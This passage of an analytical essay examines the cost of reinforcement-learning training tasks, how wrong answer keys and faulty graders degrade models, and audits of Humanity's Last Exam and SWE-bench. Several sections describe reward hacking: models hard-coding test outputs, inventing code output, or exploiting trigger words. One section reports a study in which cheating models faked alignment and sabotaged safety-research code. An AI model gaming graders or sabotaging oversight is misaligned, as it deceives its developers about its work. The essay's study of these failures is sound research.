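Large developers could afford this. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Training would add about $4.5 billion, at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task.

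The total depends heavily on how far each training task transfers:

| Training tasks bought | Number | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per job task | 188,000 | $0.19 billion |
| 100 per job task | 1.9 million | $1.9 billion |
| 1,000 per job task | 19 million | $19 billion |
| 100 per job task, separately for 1,000 employers | 1.9 billion | $1.9 trillion |

If Amodei is right about broad training, something like the first two rows may be enough, and models will learn each employer's habits from context. The last row is closer to what Patel and Sutton describe, where what matters differs between workplaces. No developer could pay for that row, so the model would have to learn on the job.

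Cost is therefore a weaker objection to the second row than quality or transfer. One of the 22 tasks O*NET lists for lawyers is to advise clients on business transactions, liability, lawsuits and their legal rights. A hundred exercises would cover little of that unless the skills they taught carried over to other cases. The vendor would also need qualified reviewers in hundreds of occupations at once.

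Lawyers also present evidence in court. Patel argues that reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same problem from the same starting point, as they can with a code repository. A trial takes months, and nobody can run it again with a different closing argument. A developer could build a simulated judge and jury, but the model would learn what persuades the simulation.

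## How much faulty tasks harm training

How carefully tasks must be collected depends on how much the faulty ones harm training. If models learned just as well from wrong answers, vendors could skip most of their reviewing and developers could buy the cheapest tasks. Two studies from 2025 seemed to suggest that models do learn as well from wrong answers.

### The case that errors don't matter

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a small model built for mathematics, and MATH-500 is a test of 500 competition problems. As Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the model improved on this test almost regardless of what the training rewarded:

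| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, rewarding every wrong attempt and no right ones. A general-purpose Qwen model still rose from about 5% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Training failed only when they reversed the rewards on half the questions, because the rewards then carried no information about which answers were right.

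They also tried ignoring the answers and rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to". The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of room to answer.

Both groups concluded that the models already had most of the ability and that training brought it out. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons by writing code it cannot run. This habit grew from 65% of its answers to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the growth to GRPO's limit on each update, which gives established habits more room to grow. If the limit is 20%, a step with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while one at 90% can rise to 100%.

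Memorization may also explain some of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's pretraining text. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grading errors, report that when given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with only 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without such leaks, so the explanation is still in dispute.

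Other models did much worse. Random rewards either had little effect on Llama or harmed it, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their summary to warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any improvement in capability.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how little the results of training on faulty tasks depend on the tasks themselves. It gave a model called OLMo-2 strings of random tokens instead of problems, and rewarded its responses at random. The outcome depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. An instruction can prompt useful behaviour that the model already has, and random updates sometimes reinforce that behaviour.

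None of this helps a developer who buys expert data to teach a model something new. Random rewards can't teach a model how to structure a corporate takeover if it doesn't already know how.

### Right answers among the wrong ones

Shao and colleagues took their wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes on a large set of mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers marked wrong and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program hadn't recognised a correct answer in an unusual format.

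The researchers then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the acceptable answers to each problem, and a program and GPT-5 compared the "wrong" answers with that list. The researchers checked samples of 100 by hand and improved GPT-5's instructions until a new sample contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong.

After training on the cleaned set, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Training on wrong answers was no better than rewarding any answer in the right format, and was sometimes worse. When the model had several tries at each problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer than before training.

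These wrong answers were easy to learn because they were the model's own mistakes. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, so by the usual measure the training seemed to be going very well. The model also began to reason less, and its average response on AIME fell from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Smaller amounts of error did less damage, but Zhu and Kang found no safe level. With 10% of answers wrong, the average score across five tests fell by 1.5 points, and with all of them wrong it fell by 9.8. If we take 9.8 points as the part of the gain that depends on correct answers, getting 10% of the answers wrong removed about 15% of it.

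The overstretched review team described earlier let the share of faulty tasks rise from 8% to 26%. If all the faults were wrong answers of this kind, and scores fell roughly in proportion to the share of faulty tasks, the extra 18 percentage points would lower the model's scores on these tests by about two or three points.

Better training methods didn't make up the loss. Zhu and Kang tried five improved versions of GRPO on a set with half its answers wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers. One of the five corrects the rewards for a known error rate, and it failed even though the researchers gave it the true rate.

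The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that small tests make single-run results unstable, and report that several well-known gains shrank or vanished under matched conditions. AIME has 30 questions a year, so a 10-point gap across two years of tests is six questions. A 1.5-point loss could easily be chance on its own, but it is more convincing because scores kept falling as Zhu and Kang added more wrong answers.

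### Human mistakes and larger models

The mathematics experiments used one small model and artificial errors. For a more realistic test, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a collection of questions in ordinary English that a model has to translate into database queries. The people who wrote the reference queries often misread ambiguous questions or misunderstood the data.

The researchers took 600 of these questions at random. One of them proposed corrections, a second checked each one, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 questions, or 62%. They then trained five models on the original set and, separately, on the corrected one. The models came from Qwen, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek and had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters. On a test whose errors another team had corrected, every model did 5.7 to 12.1% worse when trained on the original set. The method for handling a known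 error rate again did not consistently improve results, and it made OpenAI's model significantly worse.

This is the closest published experiment to the choice buyers of expert data face, and it suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model. It also shows that 600 careful corrections can help a great deal. But developers train their best models on far more than 600 tasks, and those models may already write database queries well enough that a bad example does less harm. The researchers also updated only a small set of weights added to each model.

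There is little evidence about the largest models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. None of the studies trained a model on long tasks with many actions, which vendors increasingly sell.

Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary from the investment firm that sponsored Zhu and Kang's study, concludes broadly that high-quality data remains essential. Some newer studies suggest that faulty rewards do less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to program while corrupting the rewards for whole groups of attempts. Its score fell by less than one point when they corrupted up to 20% of groups, and by about two points at 30%. However, the test had only 90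 problems, and the researchers say they haven't shown that models can withstand persistent biases.

Gupta and Joshi think that distinguishing between kinds of error resolves most of the conflict. Randomly reversed rewards don't favour any particular mistake, while an answer key full of a model's own mistakes rewards the same ones every time.

### Why random errors mostly slow training down

Suppose that a grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad attempts and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones, and that these errors are random. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right. A right attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong one with probability *a*, so the expected reward is:

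$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1 - a - b)p$$

If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, right attempts earn 1 − *a* − *b* more than wrong ones on average. The model learns from this gap. The expected reward for every attempt also includes a constant *a*, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. With no grading errors, the gap is 1. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones, the gap shrinks to 0.7. The gap is zero when *a* + *b* equals 1, and above that, wrong attempts earn more than right ones and training makes the model worse.

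Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO and tested it on about 10,000 Python problems. They started with a small Qwen model that solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems, and trained it for the same number of steps with different error rates:

| Bad attempts accepted (*a*) | Good attempts rejected (*b*) | Gap (1 − *a* − *b*) | Problems solved after training |
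|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In Rad and colleagues' theory, a smaller positive gap makes training slower but doesn't change where it ends up. A gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, so random errors still leave a developer on a fixed budget with a worse model. Many developers also penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. With such a penalty, the theory's equations show that a smaller gap lowers the level at which training settles, so extra steps don't make up the difference.

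False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same gap of 0.3, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most attempts fail, a few false positives add a lot of variation unrelated to correctness. The next table applies Rad and colleagues' formula, in which the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts is (1 − *a* − *b*) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. It assumes a large group of attempts and only one kind of error, at a rate of 5%.

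| True pass rate | Signal lost to 5% false positives | Signal lost to 5% false negatives | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong, with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 3% | 31% |
| 2% | 48% | 3% | 71% |

A grader that accepts one in 20 bad attempts does little harm on a task of medium difficulty. On a task that the model solves 2% of the time, the same grader nearly halves the training signal, and most of the attempts it rewards are wrong.

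The harm also depends on how errors are distributed within a group. Gupta and Joshi report that in the programming experiments behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupting 10% of single attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than corrupting 15% of whole groups did. This happens because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the others in its group. If all eight attempts fail and the grader reverses all eight scores, the rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the grader reverses only one, that failed attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. Lv and colleagues had expected random errors on single attempts to do little harm, so they reversed whole questions instead.

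### Four kinds of fault

The formula treats every task alike, but a real collection contains sound tasks and a few that are broken in particular ways. We can instead apply it to one faulty task at a time:

| Fault | Bad attempts accepted (*a*) | Good attempts rejected (*b*) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Those that match the key | All | Teaches the mistake in the key |
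| Overly strict tests | Few or none | Some or all | Slows learning and rewards the tests' quirks |
| Impossible task | Depends on the grader | None exist | Wastes computing, or teaches cheating |
| Open to reward hacking | More and more, as the model learns the trick | Few or none | Stops progress or reverses it |

A wrong answer key rejects every correct attempt, so *b* is 1 and the gap is −*a*, which can't be positive. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four are right, two make the same mistake as the key, and ten are wrong in some other way. The two that match the key get an advantage of +2.65, while the four right attempts and the ten other wrong ones all get −0.38.

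This is why an average error rate can be misleading. If 10% of keys are wrong, nine tasks in ten teach the right thing at full strength and the tenth teaches a mistake. The average gap over the collection hides this because it is still close to 0.9, which suggests that training will only be slightly slower. A method that adjusts every reward for a 10% error rate can't identify the faulty tasks, so it is not surprising that Zhu and Kang's attempts at correction failed.

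If no attempt matches a wrong answer key, all the rewards are zero and the task is merely useless. But even absurd keys can do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answers, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8% worse than before training. A likely reason is that only lucky guesses were rewarded. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about +3.9, so each lucky guess trained the model to guess.

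Overly strict tests reject good work, for example because a programmer gave a function a sensible name that the tests don't expect. This is common in tasks that come from old code changes. Good work usually still passes more often than bad work, but by a smaller margin. As an extreme case, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums with a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo 3 learned to repeat English words until the language detector misclassified its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

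The delay can still harm training considerably. In mathematics training that Gupta and Joshi describe, correcting an ordinary answer checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. In another study in their review, a checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but under 1% of those to the easiest. If a grader rejects half the successful attempts at a task with a 2% pass rate, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is rewarded falls from 73% to 47%.

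An impossible task with a sound grader wastes only the cost of the attempts, about $480 for one training run at Mechanize's prices. But if the grader can be fooled, the model is rewarded only for cheating. Developers often discard tasks that a model never passes, which removes the harmless impossible tasks but keeps those on which the model has already found a way to cheat.

### When the model finds the trick

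As an example of reward hacking, Auriel W describes a programming task whose grader checks only that the tests pass. The model learns to read the tests and write the expected results into its code.

Such a grader's error rate can grow during training. It may be tiny at first because few attempts use the trick, but each one that does gets a high advantage, which makes the next more likely. Egashira and colleagues had a grader accept any answer to a sum if the answer contained a particular word, and the harm depended on the word. With correct grading, the model reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it, still did the sum more or less properly, and stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code, made up the output and fell to 0.6%.

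The researchers attribute the difference to how often the model already produces the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour usually goes with right or wrong answers. Rewarding a common behaviour that usually goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to die out before it does any harm.

So a low error rate at the start doesn't guarantee good results. In another of their experiments, the grader accepted answers close to the true one. Progress stalled because within about 50 steps almost every attempt earned the reward. They then accepted near misses only on one side of the true answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results got worse. The one-sided grader seems to have taught the models to answer consistently too high or too low.

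Those experiments used small models and deliberately planted faults, but ordinary graders can fail in the same way. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, an AI judge approved responses that only began to reason, and the model trained with it ended up producing the words "Thought Process:" as 94% of its output. Another judge accepted empty answers, and five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

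However, loose tests don't always lead to cheating. Zhang's team trained a model on short programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. This inflated the rewards during training by 8.37 points, but the model did just as well on new problems and didn't exploit the gaps more over 800 steps. The wrong programs presumably had no simple trick in common.

A bad rubric can also harm training, even when the judge applies it perfectly. In a medical experiment in the same review, among the criteria a weak judge newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared responses from the model trained with the strong judge and the untrained model, without using the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge would not have helped, because someone with medical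 knowledge had to fix the rubric.

More capable models may tolerate random errors better, but they are also better at finding shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi note that a model can't exploit a fault it is too weak to trigger, and that models take more shortcuts when they train longer and reason more. A newer model may therefore exploit a task that an older one could not.

### Effects beyond the faulty task

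A study Anthropic published in November 2025 found that learning to cheat on programming tasks can have more worrying effects on a model than making it worse at programming. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own training that they knew could be cheated on. One way to cheat was to end the test program early in a way that counted as a pass.

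As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks, though nobody had trained it to. It pretended to agree with its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful purposes, and sabotaged code for safety research that it was supposed to help with. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made it behave well in similar chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

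One remedy was to tell the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the model had been learning something general from breaking rules, not just a programming trick. The researchers had picked vulnerable tasks and given the model information on how to cheat, so we can't infer from the study how often this happens by accident. But the result does mean that a buyer can't measure the harm of a hackable task by testing only the skill it was meant to teach.

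Less dramatic faults can also harm a model's performance in subjects it wasn't being trained on. Cai's team, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, trained a small Llama model on mathematics with a faulty grader. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can teach a model the unwanted habit of guessing if it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's V3 model with R1, which had much more reinforcement learning, on a set of factual questions. V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, but its accuracy was modest on those that only it attempted.

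Cheating can also pass from one model to another, because developers often have a model imitate another's successful attempts before they start reinforcement learning. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, Khalifa's team had six models imitate a collection of such attempts, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their progress only stalled. The inherited cheating disappeared when the researchers used a second, more reliable grader to keep only the attempts that had really solved the task.

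## What the record of fast human collection shows

Faulty tasks can do lasting damage to a model, so it matters whether fast collection produces more of them. Journalists have described what happens inside vendors when a large order arrives, but they rarely learn how many faulty tasks reached the buyer. Researchers who recheck finished question sets count the faults, usually without knowing how quickly the sets were made.

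### Scale AI's project for Google

Bulba Experts was a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI systems, with contributors who were supposed to be authorities in their fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents about the programme, from March 2023 to April 2024, that the business magazine Inc. obtained. Contributors flooded Bulba with what Scale's staff called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

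The contributors were independent contractors who worked through Scale's platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. The work often called for an advanced degree, but a former Remotasks manager in charge of approving submissions told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees and that there weren't enough people to track down spammers. The team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group, who spammed all of its tasks. Many spammers got paid anyway, and some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN to disguise their location.

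Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would have shut out honest experts too. It also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Other Scale files, which anyone with the link could open, listed some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

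A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before work reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted, while Google received only what passed review. But even good safeguards would have let some spam through. If half of all submissions were spam and reviewers caught 90% of it, about 9% of the delivered work would still have been spam.

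Bulba fits the view that a vendor in a hurry adds writers faster than it can add reviewers. However, many of these contributors were people Scale should never have let in, rather than experts working too fast, and a vendor only has to check a person's degree once. Bulba is therefore good evidence that mass hiring without background checks goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about a vendor that quickly hires real lawyers.

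### How Mercor staffs its projects

Mercor vets and watches its contributors more closely. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, published with New York magazine in 2026, follows an unemployed woman called Katya. She had moved from journalism into content marketing but found that AI had automated much of the work. According to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, she first saw an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting at $45 an hour or more.

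An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned Katya, and Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She then wrote prompts for a chatbot, ideal responses to them and rubrics for judging other responses. Hundreds of people worked on the same project, and each task took several hours. Katya enjoyed the work, but she didn't know which developer it was for or what the developer wanted to achieve. Keeping this secret protects the customer, but it probably makes the rubrics worse, because an author who doesn't know what a model is for has to guess which mistakes matter most.

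Projects can also end without much warning. Musen, a Mercor project for Meta, had more than 5,000 workers at its peak. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor had emailed them to say the project was ending because of "project scope changes". Several contractors had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year. According to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor soon offered them similar work on another project, Nova, for $16 an hour, $5 less than before. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong.

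None of these reports measures how the disruption affected the data. But if reviewers take a couple of months to train, as they do at Meta, a vendor that disbands a large team loses much of that training. A 24% pay cut also makes it more likely that the people with the best alternatives won't come back. However, Musen's original rate of $21 an hour was less than half what the advertisement offered Katya, so most of the work probably didn't require a professional.

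Some projects last longer. Futurism, citing interviews in The Wall Street Journal, reports that a video editor had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months.

These contributors bill by the hour, so they have less reason to rush than people paid per task. But an hourly worker can have a chatbot do the work and still bill for the time. Outsource Accelerator describes time-tracking software meant to stop Mercor's contractors from using AI to critique AI. Such software would have trouble catching someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in.

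### How often contributors submit a model's work

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. According to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts. The dismissals show that the practice continues and that agencies catch some of it, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody can count the contractors who weren't caught.

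The best recent measurements come from survey takers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy. They recruited people through the websites Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected people of using AI if they copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted to using it.

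| Website and version of the survey | People | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27% |

The differences among the Prolific groups amount to a few people and could be chance, but chance can't explain the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Workers on both sites got the same survey and the same pay, and had approval rates above 98% for past work. About 41% of the people on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. At least for this kind of work, where a company recruits seems to matter far more than how long the task is.

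Disabling copy and paste reduced the use of models but didn't produce good answers. About 29% of the people who couldn't copy and paste gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. A vendor that keeps contributors from using chatbots can therefore still get careless work.

Working fast also doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of cheating. Suspected cheaters in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of 606 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though that difference may be due to chance. But of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 64% listed unusually fast completion as one of the signs. A vendor that investigates only its fastest contributors could therefore miss many cheaters.

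Human reviewers do better, but they also miss cases. Two people who read the answers in Xu and Malkin's study accepted 11 of the 46 suspects as genuine. A simple reading question was surprisingly useful, as only 67% of the suspects answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots get this question right, so the suspects may have pasted in chatbot text for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

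None of these rates can be assumed to hold for bankers or doctors. An expert with a well-paid contract and a professional reputation has more to lose than a respondent paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey. But expert tasks take hours, which makes shortcuts more tempting. Data quality also depends on what researchers do with the suspicious answers they detect. Of the 44 researchers, 25 excluded them, but six left them in without any special treatment.

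### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. It is one of the few large collections of expert writing that outsiders can inspect. Writers had to submit questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, sent 13,000 of these to expert reviewers and included 3,000 in the first public version.

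The reviewers worked quickly and didn't have to check a question's reasoning in full if that would take more than five minutes. At five minutes each, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes about 1,100 hours, compared with 13,000 hours at an hour each.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, then checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It used one of its own agents to search the literature and asked independent specialists to judge the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, although physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms and expect it to be a solid.

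FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object.

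Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, while several leading models attempted each question up to eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and 1,143 went into a corrected set. The other 689 remain uncertain.

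This doesn't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Some of the 1,143 questions only had a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Many uncertain ones came from fields such as the humanities, where Zhai and colleagues didn't attempt repairs. But we can estimate the share with a faulty question or answer from the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 percentage points on the questions with corrections of that kind, and 9.95 points on the full set. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the corrected questions made up this share of the set:

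$$\frac{9.95}{38.04} \approx 26\%$$

The same calculation for the six other models gives 24 to 29%. The true rate could be higher, since some uncertain questions are probably wrong too. It could also be lower, because the experts looked at models' answers while making corrections and may sometimes have deferred to them.

Faulty official answers were usually wrong rather than vague or incomplete. One computer-science question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often pieces would be accepted if the same model filled both roles. The writer answered slightly less than always, because of tiny differences in how chips do the arithmetic, but in theory the answer is exactly always. The writer evidently knew the subject well, and the mistake doesn't look like the result of haste.

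The exam's selection rule also raised the share of wrong answers by itself. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key appears to fail, so the question passes the difficulty test. Suppose writers get 5% of their answers wrong and the models fail on 15% of the sound questions. By the formula given earlier for machine-made tasks, about 26% of the questions that pass will have wrong answers. A five-minute review is unlikely to catch them all, so hurried review probably did harm here, but the writers needn't have been careless or rushed.

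### Errors in programming tasks

OpenAI's reviewers checked tasks much more carefully for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 that they approved. Three software engineers reviewed each task independently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains what they missed.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of programs, but the tests also required a function called `get_annotation`, which the instruction never mentioned. In another 26, the tests covered work that wasn't in the instruction.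 For example, a mathematics library's developers had fixed three problems in one change, but the task described only one of them.

Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the collection, which matches the earlier figure of about a sixth. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and this method finds tests that reject correct work more readily than tests that accept bad work. A pass doesn't prove that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used information memorized from the program's later release notes.

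OpenAI stopped reporting results on the collection in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

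The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers flagged 9.4% of all the tasks for this, their most common complaint, while the agents flagged 4.1%. In training, these tasks are the most likely to reward bad work.

Both collections reuse changes that programmers had made to real software. Those programmers wrote their tests to check one particular solution, and often settled the details in long discussions that a model has no access to. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tests of AI models from scratch. If OpenAI is right about the cause, giving reviewers more time would fix only part of the problem.

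### Projects with more review

OpenAI points to its own GDPval collection as a better approach. Specialists write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI calls this resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. OpenAI doesn't give an error rate for GDPval, so we can't tell how much the extra care reduced errors.

The same is true of Handshake's banking tasks. The company describes its reviews in detail, but that can't replace an outside audit of the results. Mercor comes closer to such an audit with its APEX-Agents tasks. Outside experts solved 96 of them and found minor problems in 10%, though with a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be from 6 to 18%.

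| Collection | Origin of the tasks | What the auditors checked | Faults they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists writing to defeat AI models | 321 chemistry and biology questions | About 30% of answers contradicted by research |
| SWE-bench Verified | Old changes to software | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59%, or at least 16% of all 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Old changes to software | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | About 30% of all 731 |
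| APEX-Agents | Professionals writing for Mercor | 96 of 480 tasks | Minor problems in 10% |

The auditors counted different things, from minor problems with prompts to wrong answers, so their results don't show that vendors' experts make fewer mistakes. Mercor also arranged the check of its own tasks, whereas FutureHouse had no stake in the exam it criticised. The database questions that Zhu and Kang corrected had an error rate of 62%, but they came from researchers rather than from a vendor filling a rush order.

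The audits show that faults are common in human-made tasks, including ones that several qualified people have approved. They also give some support to the idea that short reviews are unreliable, since longer checks of Humanity's Last Exam found hundreds of faults that reviews of a few minutes had missed. But three independent reviews of each SWE-bench task also missed faults, so the number of reviewers matters less than whether someone tries to do the task without seeing the answer.

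Conclusions about the speed of collection are harder to draw because the known cases aren't a fair sample. Inc. wrote about Bulba because it went badly, and a project that delivered 100,000 good tasks on time would probably never have made the news. Auditors also tend to pick famous collections that already look suspicious. Nobody has a complete list of fast and slow projects to sample from.

Test collections may also be unrepresentative. Their creators expect outsiders to look for mistakes, which gives them a reason to be careful. Tasks that vendors sell for training stay private, but buyers usually check them before use. It isn't clear which kind has more faults.

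### The missing comparison

To find out whether speed lowers quality, researchers would have to follow one vendor as it increased its output of one kind of task. They could give a random sample of each month's tasks to outside experts, who would solve each task without seeing the answer or knowing when it was written. The definition of a fault would have to stay the same, and so would the difficulty of the tasks, since harder ones are easier to get wrong.

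The samples wouldn't need to be very large. In the earlier example, the share of faulty tasks rose from 8% to 16% when output grew by 20% a month and reviewer training lagged behind. Checking about 260 tasks from each of two batches would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that big. At five hours per task and $100 an hour, the whole test would cost about $260,000, less than the price of a good imitation of Slack.

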